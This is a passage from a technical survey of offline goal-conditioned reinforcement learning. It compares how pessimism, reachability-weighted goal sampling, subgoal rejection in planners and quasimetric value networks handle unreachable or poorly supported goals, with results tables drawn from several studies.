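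In these tests, the method penalizes unseen actions only at goals used in training, but the penalty can still affect unseen goals indirectly. Reaching the lower half of the plane takes downward moves, which are probably rare in recordings of the upper half-circle. If the penalty lowers the value of those moves for every training goal, the network may also undervalue them for unseen goals that require them.

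The study therefore measures how much caution about actions hurts performance on unseen goals. It doesn't test a method like CGCIVL, which lowers goal values directly and might give up more goals.

### A bound on the loss at unseen goals

Yang and colleagues also proved an upper limit on how much worse a policy can do than an expert on unfamiliar state–goal pairs. Here the loss is the expert's value minus the policy's value, averaged over the test pairs. With probability at least 1 − δ,

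loss ≤ 2R/(1 − γ)² · ( I + E + D + √((log 2|Π| + log(1/δ)) / 2m) ),

where R is the largest possible reward for one step. (Their reward is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere.) The terms in the brackets are:

- I, the imitation error, which is how far the learned policy's actions differ from those of the policy it imitates, measured on the training distribution.
- E, the expert gap, which is how far the imitated policy differs from a true expert. Giving more weight to better recorded actions reduces it.
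- D, the distribution shift, which is 0 if training and test pairs have the same distribution and 2 if they don't overlap at all.
- The square root, which allows for an unrepresentative sample. It shrinks as the number of training samples m grows, and increases with |Π|, the number of policies under consideration. Yang and colleagues use this term to justify relabeling, which creates more training samples.

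The proof assumes an expert policy that also works for the test pairs, so the bound isn't informative about unreachable goals. The bound is also very loose. At γ = 0.98, the discount factor used in the experiments, the factor in front of the brackets is 5,000, although no policy can lose more than 50. On the larger circle, D is close to 2, so the bound is about 10,000. It therefore can't explain why WGCSL reaches up to 81 percent of the goals on that circle.

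It is more useful as a list of things to improve. It has no term for pessimism, so it doesn't prove that pessimism hurts.

### Optimism about goals, caution about actions

The method that Yang and colleagues built from this list is called GOAT. It extends WGCSL and aims to reduce E and D. It trains five Q networks and imitates each recorded action with the weight

u(s,g) · exp(2A) · e(A).

The advantage A is r + γV(s′,g) − V(s,g), the same difference as in GCIVL's loss, with V averaged over the five networks. The factor e(A) is 1 for actions whose advantage is above a threshold and 0.05 for the rest. On most tasks, the threshold rises during training until only the top fifth of actions keep their full weight.

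The remaining factor, u(s,g), depends on how much the five networks disagree about a pair. It ranges from 0.5 where they agree most to 1 where they disagree most. Networks tend to disagree about pairs that are rare in the data, so u makes the training distribution more even. Yang and colleagues proved that a uniform distribution gives the smallest worst-case D. But reweighting can only strengthen pairs already in the data, so it can't add goals from the larger circle.

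In practice, u gave more weight to pairs in which the goal was far from the state, and to pairs on which the policy imitated the recorded action poorly. GOAT is optimistic about goals in that it trains harder on uncertain ones, but it is cautious about actions because it imitates only recorded ones. For an off-support goal, the agent relies on the policy network to generalize and does not use a value estimate. On the larger circle, GOAT succeeded in 48, 69 and 92 percent of attempts with the three datasets, compared with 40, 53 and 81 percent for WGCSL.

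### Twenty-six robot tasks

Yang and colleagues then built a benchmark of nine task groups using a simulated robot arm and a simulated hand. Each group has its own dataset of 200 to 20,000 recordings. In one group, the arm pushes a block across a table, and every recording starts and ends with the block on the right. The familiar task is to push the block from one place on the right to another. The three unfamiliar tasks are to push it from left to right, from right to left, and from one place on the left to another.

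The benchmark has 9 familiar and 17 unfamiliar tasks. In four of the unfamiliar tasks, the goal is in the familiar region and only the starting position is new. The benchmark therefore measures success on unseen state–goal pairs, not just unseen goals, although the table below uses the usual labels of "seen" and "unseen" goals.

The table gives average success rates in percent over five training runs. The last column divides the unseen score by the seen one.

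| Method | Seen goals | Unseen goals | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOAT with expectile regression | 91.2 | 70.9 | 78 |
| GOAT | 90.3 | 67.9 | 75 |
| IQL+HER | 89.3 | 60.0 | 67 |
| WGCSL | 88.1 | 62.1 | 70 |
| GoFAR | 83.3 | 40.5 | 49 |
| CQL+HER | 68.7 | 46.5 | 68 |
| MSG+HER | 68.5 | 43.1 | 63 |
| Plain imitation, relabeled | 62.3 | 28.8 | 46 |
| Plain imitation | 59.5 | 21.7 | 36 |
| DDPG+HER | 44.6 | 23.7 | 53 |

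GoFAR is another weighted imitation method, but it doesn't use relabeling. MSG+HER trains several Q networks and lowers an action's value when their disagreement indicates uncertainty, whereas GOAT responds to uncertainty with more training.

Most of GOAT's improvement over plain imitation comes from choosing better actions to copy. When Yang and colleagues added its components one at a time, weighting by advantage and nearly discarding weak actions raised success on unseen goals by a combined 33 points, and the uncertainty weight u added 4.5 points. They tuned the settings for u and the expectile separately for each task group, which may favor GOAT somewhat.

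### Does pessimism explain the gap?

CQL+HER scores 16 points below WGCSL, a weighted imitation method, on unseen goals. Yang and colleagues suggest that this is because pessimism restrains generalization, but the gap is larger on seen goals, at 19 points. CQL+HER keeps 68 percent of its seen-goal success on unseen goals, and WGCSL keeps 70 percent. If CQL+HER had kept the same share as WGCSL, it would have scored only 2 points higher on unseen goals.

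GoFAR's results are also evidence against a simple contrast between imitation and pessimism. It beats CQL+HER by 15 points on seen goals but trails it by 6 on unseen ones. Yang and colleagues found that adding relabeling to GoFAR greatly improved its performance on unseen goals.

Averages over all nine groups include tasks that CQL+HER hasn't learned, such as sliding a puck or moving the simulated hand. A fairer comparison uses only the four groups where both methods succeed on at least 90 percent of seen goals.

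| Task group | CQL+HER, seen | CQL+HER, unseen | WGCSL, seen | WGCSL, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach, left and right | 100.0 | 94.5 | 100.0 | 97.8 |
| Reach, near and far | 100.0 | 88.0 | 100.0 | 89.0 |
| Pick up, left and right | 91.9 | 84.1 | 93.8 | 88.8 |
| Pick up, low and high | 100.0 | 44.6 | 98.6 | 66.6 |

In three groups, CQL+HER is 1 to 5 points behind on unseen goals. In the fourth, where the arm must lift a block higher than in any recording, it is 22 points behind. This larger gap is the benchmark's best evidence that a pessimistic method can give up many reachable goals even when it reliably reaches familiar ones.

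CQL+HER and WGCSL differ in more than pessimism. CQL+HER trains its policy to maximize Q, while WGCSL imitates recorded actions, and this difference alone can affect success. When Yang and colleagues added the CQL penalty to WGCSL and kept the imitation step, the penalty didn't help.

CQL+HER and DDPG+HER differ only in CQL's penalty, so comparing them isolates its effect. On unseen goals, the penalty nearly doubles average success, from 24 to 46 percent. In the two reaching groups, both methods succeed on at least 95 percent of seen goals, and the penalty still adds about 21 percentage points on unseen ones. Some pessimism therefore gains more reachable goals than it gives up, at least for an agent that would otherwise use its Q-values uncorrected.

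Stronger pessimism can reverse this. Yang and colleagues varied c, which sets how heavily MSG+HER penalizes disagreement between its networks.

| Penalty strength c | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen goals | 60.1 | 65.4 | 68.5 | 69.9 |
| Unseen goals | 41.0 | 42.4 | 43.1 | 39.4 |

Increasing the pessimism penalty c up to 5 raised scores on both seen and unseen goals. Increasing it from 5 to 7 raised the score on seen goals by 1.4 points but lowered the score on unseen goals by 3.7. Someone who tuned the penalty only on seen goals would therefore have chosen 7.

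Pessimism in the value loss also helped weighted imitation. GCIVL uses an expectile of 0.9, which favors better outcomes, but the version of GOAT with expectile regression uses 0.1 or 0.3, which favors worse ones. These low expectiles raised success on unseen goals by 3 points for both GOAT and WGCSL, and WGCSL did better with lower expectiles. Yang and colleagues suggest that the lower expectile ranks recorded actions more accurately. But success on unseen goals fell by 4 points on the task of sliding a puck to far goals and by 5 on the simulated hand.

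Some design choices that have little to do with pessimism affect success on unseen goals more than it does. When Yang and colleagues replaced GOAT's Q functions with functions of the state and goal alone, success on unseen goals fell from 67.9 to 51.4 percent, while success on seen goals fell by 2.5 points.

An agent can sometimes recover lost goals through practice. In another test, Yang and colleagues took agents trained on one side of the table and let them practice on both. Most learned faster than an untrained agent. GOAT learned fastest, and CQL+HER improved slowly.

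### When the data already cover more

The methods in these tests learned from recordings of fairly skilled policies, restricted to one region. Bagatella and Martius instead studied goal-reaching with exploratory data, collected by an agent that sought out situations its model of the environment predicted poorly. Such data cover the environment more evenly and leave fewer goals off-support.

The table compares four ways of learning values by their success rates, in percent, when the agent plans ahead using the learned values. TD3 is a standard method for agents that practice live. It has no special protection for offline use, though it is mildly pessimistic because it takes the lower of two Q estimates. CRR imitates recorded actions, weighted by value. MBPO also trains on steps simulated by a learned model, and MOPO adds a penalty wherever that model is uncertain.

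| Method | Large maze | Button room | Pushing | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 30.1 | 23.2 | 69.3 | 37.9 |
| CRR | 3.1 | 32.1 | 19.0 | 20.6 |
| MBPO | 6.0 | 6.8 | 71.9 | 22.2 |
| MOPO | 2.5 | 2.5 | 88.4 | 44.4 |

No offline correction was consistently better than TD3. In further tests, neither IQL nor WGCSL was either, so weighted imitation had no general advantage here. Comparing MOPO with MBPO roughly shows the penalty's effect. The penalty clearly helped in pushing and the kitchen but lowered success in the button room, and the difference in the maze is too small to interpret.

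This fits earlier results on agents with ordinary rewards. In *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data* (2022), plain TD3, again trained on exploratory data, consistently outperformed CQL, CRR and a version of TD3 that stays close to the recorded actions. In *Simple Ingredients for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), adding data from other tasks improved plain TD3 but reduced the performance of every offline method tested, and on a humanoid the reduction was more than half.

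However, pessimism doesn't always start to hurt performance as data grow more varied. In *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data*, Jeen, Bewley and Cullen (2023) trained agents to perform any task in an environment without being told the tasks in advance. They adapted CQL's penalty to lower the values of unseen actions for all tasks at once. The penalty improved overall performance on small, poor datasets and did not reduce it on large, diverse ones. In one maze, they removed every leftward move from the data. The agent without the penalty reached neither of two goals, while the agent with it reached both.

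Jeen and colleagues found that a fixed penalty strength made performance fragile, so they adjusted the strength throughout training. This may partly explain why their penalty did no harm on diverse data.

The quality of the recorded behavior matters too. Bagatella and Martius expect offline methods to do better than TD3 on near-expert data, but plain imitation can do better than offline methods on such data. *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that offline methods generalized to new tasks better than imitation on data of mixed quality, but that CQL was weaker when most recordings came from experts.

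### The structure of pessimism

*Generalization in offline RL* (Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer, 2026) argues that the pattern of pessimism matters more than the amount. Its example is a two-jointed arm whose hand must reach the center of a circle. The arm's shoulder sits at one of four points on the circle during training and anywhere on the circle during testing. Rotating the whole arm doesn't change which joint movements are best, so a good value function should give the same values after a rotation.

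They trained networks to reproduce two sets of hand-constructed pessimistic values. One set was equally pessimistic at all four shoulder positions, while in the other the pattern of lowered values changed from one position to the next. The table gives the average return at new positions, where the best possible return is about 1. The column headings give the largest amount by which any value was too low.

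| Largest underestimate | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same at every position | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Different at each position | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.23 |

A consistent pattern did no harm, even when values were too low by ten times the best return, but performance fell as pessimism grew when the pattern was inconsistent. At the highest level of pessimism, the network with the inconsistent pattern also failed at many of the training positions, so poor generalization isn't the only reason for its low score.

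Weltevrede and colleagues also try to prove that, for very wide networks, symmetric pessimism can be arbitrarily large without harming generalization, provided the best action's value stays far enough above those of the others. The proof assumes that pessimistic values are no larger in absolute size than the true ones, which doesn't hold in general. If the true value is −10, for example, an estimate of −1,000 is more pessimistic but larger in absolute size. The experiment supports the claim for the levels of pessimism tested, but the proof doesn't establish it for unlimited levels.

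In real offline training, the data determine which moves the agent is pessimistic about, which could explain the results on the half-circle. On an open plane, the best move depends only on the direction and distance to the goal, but CQL's penalty depends on which moves the data contain. An agent trained mainly on the upper half could therefore be pessimistic about moving down but not up. Nobody has tested this explanation on Yang and colleagues' task.

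Weltevrede and colleagues tested a way to restore the symmetry. They trained the arm with IQL on data from a single shoulder position and added a loss term that made the policy choose the same action after rotations of 90 degrees. The average return at new positions rose from 0.49 to 0.98 with expert data and from 0.32 to 0.85 with poor data. Adding rotated copies of the poor data instead of the loss term gave an average return of 0.61. The loss term applied only to the policy, so the improvement didn't require less pessimistic values.

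This approach requires knowing the symmetry in advance, and a wrong assumption can bring back overestimation. In the corridor maze, assuming that a robot can reverse every recorded move would give the correct value of −3.94 for the trip from E back to A. But because the data include a drop from the ledge L to cell A, the same assumption would give the climb from A to L a value of −1, when the correct value is −100.

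## Can an agent be kept to goals that its data support?

Pessimism lowers the value of a poorly supported goal, but the agent still trains on that goal and can still choose it. A support constraint instead limits which goals are available. During training, it can limit which goals the algorithm pairs with each recorded state. In an agent that plans through subgoals, it can rule out subgoals that the data don't support. Both uses require an estimate of whether a goal is reachable, and errors in that estimate either admit unreachable goals or exclude reachable ones.

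### Swapping goals between recordings

Constraining training goals only makes sense if training uses goals from other recordings. *Swapped goal-conditioned offline reinforcement learning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple algorithm for adding them. It replaces the goal of a recorded transition with one drawn at random from the dataset, recomputes the reward, and trains on both the original and the altered transition. This has much the same effect as the random goals in the usual training mixture.

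Suppose that each recording in the corridor maze has its last cell as its goal. Changing the goal of A→B→C to E creates a useful example, because the agent can reach E by stitching. Changing the goal of C→D→E to A creates a bad one, because both recorded moves lead away from A and no recording leads back.

Yang, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that swapping produces pairs of this second kind. They assume that every goal in the environment is reachable from every state, an assumption the ledge L would violate. Their training method also restricts values to the range from −H to 0, where H is the length of the longest task, and gives less weight to imitating actions that look bad for the new goal. But the range excludes only extreme errors, since a value of −5 for an unreachable goal is well inside it.

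They tested seven offline algorithms with and without swapping, on datasets of 500 expert and 2,000 random trajectories. In a point maze, where recorded paths can meet, swapping significantly raised the average return of six of them, for example from 28.0 to 51.3 for TD3BC, which maximizes Q while imitating the recorded actions. Their own algorithm's return rose from 34.7 to 58.2. But on three of four tasks in which a simulated hand turns an object, their algorithm scored 2 to 5 points lower with swapping, though the scores varied so much that these drops may be noise.

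### Weighting goals by reachability

Two of the same researchers, Yang and Pajarinen (2025), later tried to keep the useful swaps and train less on the others. In *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling*, they draw goals at random but give more weight to those that look reachable. They do this partly because an algorithm such as TD3BC copies the recorded action whatever the goal is, so when the goal is random, the policy can learn an action that leads somewhere else.

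The data contain no confirmed examples of unreachable goals, which rules out ordinary classification. Yang and Pajarinen therefore use positive–unlabeled learning. Hindsight relabeling provides the positive examples. Random goals provide unlabeled examples, some reachable and some not. A classifier C turns the Q-value of each example into a score between 0 and 1 by minimizing

η · avg⁺[−log C] + max( 0, avgᵘ[−log(1 − C)] − η · avg⁺[−log(1 − C)] ),

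where avg⁺ is the average over the positive examples and avgᵘ the average over the random ones. (The paper prints the terms inside the maximum with the opposite sign; this is the standard form of the loss.) The first term pushes the scores of positive examples up. The second treats all random examples as unreachable, then subtracts the share of that loss that comes from reachable ones. The constant η is the assumed proportion of random goals that are reachable, which Yang and Pajarinen set to one half.

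Each random goal then gets the weight

w(s,a,g) = exp C(Q(s,a,g)) / average of exp C(Q(s,a,g′)) over random goals g′,

and the training of both the Q function and the policy uses these weights. The classifier and the Q function train in alternation, so early scores come from a Q function that has barely learned anything.

Because C lies between 0 and 1, no goal can have more than about 2.7 times the weight of another. If half the random goals are unreachable and the classifier is perfect, their share of the total weight falls from 50 to 27 percent. If nine in ten are unreachable, it falls only from 90 to 77 percent. Yang and Pajarinen chose the exponential so that a reachable goal with a badly underestimated value would never drop out of training. The method therefore slows the learning of some joins between trajectories but doesn't eliminate them. GOAT did the opposite, giving uncertain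 pairs more weight.

The table shows average scores for TD3BC with uniform sampling (before the arrow) and with reachability weights (after the arrow). The datasets mix expert and random trajectories in different proportions.

| Expert share | Push an object | Pick up and place | Rotate a block | Rotate an egg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 28.2 → 34.2 | 28.2 → 31.6 | 32.8 → 49.4 | 34.0 → 48.2 |
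| 30% | 11.8 → 30.1 | 16.7 → 26.2 | 23.2 → 27.4 | 26.7 → 31.8 |
| 10% | 4.6 → 28.3 | 3.6 → 23.8 | 17.9 → 17.5 | 7.8 → 20.7 |

Yang and Pajarinen conclude that the weights help less when the data contain few expert demonstrations. That holds for the block-rotation task, but in the two robot-arm tasks, pushing and picking up, the weights helped most with the fewest demonstrations.

These gains don't show that the weights corrected inflated values. MCQ, an algorithm that adjusts the values of unseen actions and has no imitation term like TD3BC's, gained at most 1.3 points from the weights on pushing, whatever the share of expert data. Even without the weights, it scored 31.8 on pushing with 10 percent expert data, more than TD3BC did with them. Much of TD3BC's gain on that task may therefore come from copying fewer irrelevant actions. Better values may also have helped, since MCQ gained about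 10 points on rotating the block with 50 percent expert data.

A useful comparison would be TD3BC with random goals in value training but not in policy training. Park, Frans and colleagues found on OGBench that policies usually do better when trained without random goals. If removing random goals from policy training alone produced the same gains, the reachability estimate would be unnecessary.

### Does the estimate inherit the error?

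The classifier's only input is the Q-value, so it can't detect when a Q-value is wrong. Its score rises with Q, so the classifier ranks goals exactly as the Q function does.

In the dead-end example by Ke and colleagues, the move to the dead end has a higher estimated value than the correct move. Any classifier whose score rises with Q therefore rates the goal as more reachable through the dead end. The weights would then direct slightly more training to the wrong move, and that extra training couldn't correct the stuck value.

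The classifier can also mistake distance for unreachability. If C could take any shape, the loss above would be smallest at

C(q) = η · p⁺(q) / pᵘ(q),

up to a maximum of 1, where p⁺(q) and pᵘ(q) are the frequencies of the value q among the positive and the random examples. The score therefore measures how typical a value is of goals within a single trajectory. If a goal is further away than any recording is long, its correct value hardly ever occurs among the positive examples, and it gets a score near 0 even if the agent could reach it by joining several recordings.

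Suppose γ = 0.99 and every recording lasts 50 steps. The positive examples then have values down to −39.5. A goal that takes 150 steps to reach, by joining at least three recordings, has a correct value of −77.9. If an unreachable goal behind a wall has an inflated value of −60, the classifier rates it above the 150-step goal, and the method trains on it more.

Yang and Pajarinen say they don't aim to identify reachability accurately and prefer to accept some unreachable goals. They list their method's dependence on reliable Q-values as a limitation. In a small maze with three kinds of recorded trajectory, their weights were lower in areas they describe as unreachable, while two other weighting methods gave less sensible patterns. The estimate can evidently be useful when the Q-values are already roughly right.

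A classifier that takes the state and goal as inputs would make its own errors rather than just repeating Q's. But it would still learn from the same recordings, which contain no failures.

### LEAP: searching for subgoals

A constraint can also be applied to the choice of subgoals. *Planning with Goal-Conditioned Policies* (Nasiriany, Pong and colleagues, 2019) is an early example. Its agents learn by practicing rather than offline, but the paper shows clearly how a search can exploit errors in a value function.

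Their method, LEAP, splits a long task into short ones. Unlike the value function used so far, LEAP's V(s,g,t) is the negative of the distance that remains to g after the policy has tried to reach it for t steps. If the agent is 2 units from g after 25 steps, the value is −2. For a plan with subgoals g₁, …, g_K, LEAP computes this value for every leg, from the current state to g₁, from g₁ to g₂ and so on to the final goal. A good plan has values near 0 on every leg, so LEAP looks for the subgoals that make the lowest value as high as possible.

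In one task, the agent has to get around a U-shaped wall, and both its observations and its subgoals are images of the room from above. Three small color images contain more than 10,000 numbers, and only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations of those numbers show real positions in the room. The value function was trained only on real images, but it also outputs values for meaningless ones.

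A search over all images would tend to find the ones with the most inflated values. Suppose the planner considers 1,000 real subgoals, each with a true value of −10 and an estimation error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate among them averages about −6.8. Suppose it also considers 1,000 meaningless images. Their estimates average −50 but have a standard deviation of 15, because the network was not trained on anything like them. The highest of these estimates averages about −1.4. The planner picks the image with the highest estimate, so it usually picks a meaningless one, even though meaningless images have much lower estimates on average.

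This is the maximization bias described earlier, and it is worse here because there are many candidates and errors are larger outside the data. A meaningless image that looks close to both the start and the goal also creates a false shortcut through the wall.

LEAP restricts the search with a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress each image into a short list of numbers, called a latent code, and reconstruct the image from it. Training makes the codes of real images follow a standard bell-curve distribution p(z), called the prior. The planner searches over codes z₁, …, z_K instead of images and minimizes

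size of the worst shortfall − λ · [ log p(z₁) + … + log p(z_K) ].

The second part penalizes codes that are unlikely under the prior. The penalty is λ times −log p(z), which for a standard bell curve is half the squared length of z plus a constant. LEAP's codes for images have 16 numbers, so a typical code has a squared length of about 16 and, ignoring the constant, a penalty of about 8λ. A code three times as long has a penalty of about 72λ. At λ = 0.1, the difference is about 6.4 units, which is large for a room 8 units wide.

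The search starts with 1,000 random sequences of codes. It keeps the best 5 percent, draws 1,000 new sequences similar to those, and repeats this 15 times. The agent pursues the first subgoal in the result for a fixed number of steps, then plans again.

Nasiriany and colleagues tested a planner that searches over images directly. The planner found subgoals that scored well but didn't look like any real view of the room, and the agent performed much worse. The test removed both the compression and the penalty, so it doesn't isolate the penalty's effect.

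As the penalty weight λ rose, the chosen subgoals became more typical of the data but had lower estimated values. Performance peaked at intermediate values, λ = 0.01 for the room and λ = 0.1 for an ant that had to walk around a long wall. If the penalty is too strong, the agent passes over reachable subgoals that are unusual but useful. For example, a narrow doorway might appear in very few training images even though every route passes through it.

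With a suitable λ, LEAP was the only method compared that got the ant around the wall. The autoencoder for the ant was trained on a set of valid positions in the maze, which helped.

The penalty measures whether a subgoal resembles the training data, not whether the agent can reach it from its current state. A clear image of the robot on the ledge L would have an ordinary code. Only the value function could rule out that subgoal when the robot is in the corridor, and its estimate may be inflated.

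### Impossible targets and closed-off states

Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2025), in *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*, treat these as separate problems. Their agents learn online, by acting in small grid worlds. A generator network proposes targets, and a planner chooses among them. The proposals fall into three groups:

- Reachable targets, which some policy can reach from the current state.
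- Impossible targets, which are not states of the environment at all. An image of the grid with no agent in it is one example.
- Closed-off states, which are real but unreachable from the current state.

In one of their environments, an agent has to collect a sword and a shield and then defeat a monster, while avoiding lava squares that end the episode. The agent can't drop either item. Once it has picked up the sword, it can't reach any state in which it has no sword, including the one it was in a moment earlier. For example, an agent with only the sword can't reach a state with only the shield.

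A state that the agent can no longer reach still looks normal, so a test for unusual images won't catch it. For example, when the agent already has both items, its planner may consider a target in which the agent has neither. If the planner wrongly treats that target as reachable and finds a good route onward from it, it adopts a plan that the agent can't carry out.

Zhao and colleagues leave the generator alone and add an evaluator, a separate network that estimates when the policy will first reach a target. If D(s,g) is that arrival time, the learning rule is

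D(s,g) ← 1 + D(s′,g),

where s′ is the next state. D(s′,g) is 0 if s′ satisfies the target and infinite if the episode ends there without success. The next action comes from the agent's own policy for the target, so the rule involves no maximum over actions and avoids the maximization bias that comes with one. For an unreachable target, each round of updates adds another step, and the estimate keeps growing.

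The evaluator outputs a probability for each arrival time instead of a single average. In the experiments, its histogram has 16 bins, and the last one also covers longer times and never arriving. If the probabilities are 60 percent for 3 steps, 30 percent for 5 steps and 10 percent for the last bin, the chance of arriving is 60 percent within 4 steps and 90 percent within 10. An average of 4.9 steps, counting the last bin as 16, would not show the risk of never arriving.

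The last bin also has a drawback, because the evaluator cannot distinguish a target 20 steps away from one the agent can never reach. This may matter little for a planner that needs only nearby subgoals, but a planner that needs a distant target could wrongly reject it.

### Training the evaluator on unreachable targets

An evaluator trained only on pairs from the same episode gets almost no examples of unreachable targets, so its estimates for them depend on generalization. Zhao and colleagues add two relabeling strategies to supply such examples.

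The first, called Generate, pairs a recorded transition with a target from the generator, so the evaluator trains on the same kinds of target that the planner will later consider, including impossible ones. The other, PerTask, pairs the transition with a state from any episode of the same task. If the agent picked up the sword first in one episode and the shield first in another, PerTask can pair a sword-only state with a shield-only target. The evaluator can then learn that the target can't be reached from that state. PerTask can't produce impossible targets, because it uses only states that the agent has visited.

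PerTask does roughly what random goals already do in standard offline training. Generate differs more from standard training because it uses targets that no dataset contains. The main version of the evaluator takes half its targets from the same episode and a quarter from each of these two new strategies.

The training mixture also involves a trade-off because, with a fixed amount of training, every unreachable or distant target replaces a nearby one. Zhao and colleagues note that nearby reachable targets matter most for planning. They tested two main planning agents, and Generate appeared to make estimates for reachable targets less accurate in Skipper but more accurate in LEAP.

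### How often agents chose unreachable subgoals

Skipper proposes a set of candidate states, connects them in a graph with estimated travel times, and heads for the next state on the best path. Zhao and colleagues trained both agents on 50 fixed layouts and tested them on 80 new ones, with 20 training runs for each version. Because the grids were small, the researchers could calculate the true arrival times and measure the evaluator's errors directly.

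In the sword-and-shield game, about 3 percent of the generator's targets were impossible and about 5 percent were closed off. LEAP needs every subgoal in its chain to be reachable. If 8 percent of proposals are bad and each chain contains three independent proposals, about 22 percent of chains contain at least one bad subgoal, even before the search starts to favor inflated values. LEAP failed so often on the 12-by-12 grid that Zhao and colleagues tested it on an 8-by-8 grid instead.

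With the evaluator, Skipper chose impossible targets and closed-off states significantly less often in the sword-and-shield game, and LEAP's planned chains contained fewer of both. In a simpler environment, where the agent starts with both items and no state is closed off, both agents chose fewer impossible targets. Zhao and colleagues report these decreases as curves over training, not as single percentages. Both agents also succeeded more often on the new layouts in both environments.

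Comparing evaluators trained with different mixtures helps explain the improvement. Skipper chose fewer impossible targets when its evaluator was trained more with Generate, and fewer closed-off states when it was trained more with PerTask. In the sword-and-shield game, where closed-off states are the main danger, Skipper succeeded most often with PerTask and no Generate. LEAP did best there with Generate and no PerTask, probably because that mixture gave it the most accurate estimates for reachable targets. Avoiding bad subgoals therefore accounts for only part of the improvement.

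Training the generator only on later states of the same episode produced far fewer closed-off states than training it on states from any point in the episode or from other episodes. But *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao's thesis, which covers the same experiments, notes that none of these choices eliminated unreachable targets.

The evaluator can also protect value learning. Zhao and colleagues attached it to Dyna, an agent that updates its values using next states imagined by a learned model. If the evaluator estimated less than a 5 percent chance of reaching an imagined state in one step, the agent skipped the update. The agent's values became more accurate and its performance improved, which suggests that bootstrapping from impossible states had been harming both.

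### What changes without practice

When the evaluator rejects a reachable target, the agent may turn to a riskier alternative. An online agent can get another target from the generator or explore at random, and its experience becomes new training data. If it happens to reach the rejected target, that data can be used to correct the evaluator. An offline agent can also get another target, but it can't collect new data to correct the evaluator.

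Online agents also see real failures, such as an episode that ends in lava, but relabeled recordings contain no such failures. An offline evaluator would also have stuck values at the ends of recordings.

Suppose an evaluator learned only from the corridor recordings, but its estimates for unconnected pairs still reached the last bin. It would correctly reject the ledge L as a target for a robot in cell A, but it would also reject A as a target for a robot in E, although the robot could drive back in four steps. For real states, the constraint would therefore lose the same reachable goals as a penalty that lowers the value of every unconnected pair.

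Rejecting impossible targets doesn't have this drawback if the evaluator identifies them correctly, because no policy could reach them. A planner that takes its subgoals only from recorded states avoids impossible targets without an evaluator. But L is also a recorded state, so the planner must still determine that the robot can't climb back up to it.

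## Can the structure of the value function prevent the error?

A penalty lowers the network's value estimates for unfamiliar state–goal pairs, and a constraint keeps the agent from acting on them. Another approach is to change how the network generalizes to these pairs. An ordinary network tends to give similar values to positions with similar coordinates, which is why GCIVL's high values extend to positions on the other side of a wall. If a network could only represent functions that behave like travel times, its estimates might reflect distance along the corridors instead.

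### Networks that output a distance

Wang and Isola (2022), in *Improved Representation of Asymmetrical Distances with Interval Quasimetric Embeddings*, built a network whose output is always a quasimetric. In an interval quasimetric embedding, or IQE, an encoder turns each state into a table of numbers. Let u be the table for the state and v the table for the goal. Row i contributes the distance

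dᵢ(u,v) = length of [uᵢ₁, max(uᵢ₁,vᵢ₁)] ∪ … ∪ [uᵢₗ, max(uᵢₗ,vᵢₗ)].

When a number is larger for the goal than for the state, the two values mark out an interval on the number line, and the row's distance is the total length these intervals cover. The network then adds up the rows' distances, or combines their average and maximum.

Two rows of one number each are enough to represent the ledge in the corridor maze. Suppose the code for L is (0, 1000) and the code for A is (1, 0). From L to A, the first number rises by 1 and the second falls, so the distance is 1. From A to L, the first number falls and the second rises by 1,000, so the distance is 1,000. The triangle inequality holds automatically because a detour through a third state covers at least the same stretch of the number line.

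Wang and Isola proved that one version of IQE can exactly represent any quasimetric on a finite set of states, as long as all the distances are finite. That includes incorrect ones such as straight-line distance, which ignores walls but is still a valid quasimetric because it obeys the triangle inequality.

The structure helps by making the values of different positions constrain each other. Suppose the network has learned that position w is 300 steps from the goal and that position s is 10 steps from w. The triangle inequality then requires s to be at least 290 steps from the goal, while an ordinary network could give s any value.

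Wang and Isola tested the networks on a graph of 685,230 web pages, where the distance is the number of links from one page to another. For reachable pages, IQE's predictions were off by 1.3 links on average, compared with 2.1 for the best ordinary network. For unreachable pages, IQE predicted an average distance of 118 links and the ordinary network predicted 60. Adding a loss term that penalized violations of the triangle inequality raised the ordinary network's prediction only to 61. However, all these networks were trained on true distances, which an offline agent doesn't have.

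### Pushing states apart

Wang, Torralba and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning*, designed a training objective for such networks. Their method, Quasimetric RL or QRL, does not use bootstrapping. With a cost of 1 per step, it maximizes

average of d(s,g) over random states s and goals g,

subject to

average of max(0, d(s,s′) − 1)² over recorded transitions ≤ ε².

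The constraint keeps the two ends of each recorded step at most about one step apart, and the objective pushes everything else as far apart as possible. Wang and colleagues compare this to pulling on two objects joined by several chains. The objects can move apart only until the shortest chain is taut, so their final distance is the length of that chain.

In the corridor maze, four recorded steps link A to E, so the triangle inequality limits d(A,E) to 4, and the push raises it to that limit. No chain of recorded steps leads from A to the ledge L, so d(A,L) keeps growing and the value −d(A,L) keeps falling. The value of the trip from E back to A also keeps falling, although the robot could make that trip. QRL therefore undervalues this reachable goal, as CGCIVL's penalty does. But recorded steps protect connected pairs more directly in QRL than under the penalty, because they limit how far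 the push can lower those pairs' values.

To keep training stable, Wang and colleagues weaken the push for distances that are already large. With their default settings, it falls to half its maximum strength at 500 steps and to less than 1 percent at 1,000. The push also works only if the network can separate two positions on opposite sides of a wall. The proof that QRL recovers the true distances assumes that actions have no random outcomes and that training covers the environment well.

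A small test on MountainCar, in which a car has to build up speed to climb a hill, shows that good guesses can improve performance. The data came from random driving, and the agents had to reach nine different states. On a scale where a planner with full knowledge of the environment scores 100, Q-learning with hindsight relabeling scored 22 and QRL scored 86. A planner that knew only the recorded transitions scored 76, so QRL evidently generalized well to some moves missing from the data. Q-learning with a quasimetric network also scored 86, which suggests that the network mattered more than the objective here.

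### Which part helps, the objective or the network?

Kang and colleagues separated these two parts by training GCIVL and QRL with both an ordinary network and IQE.

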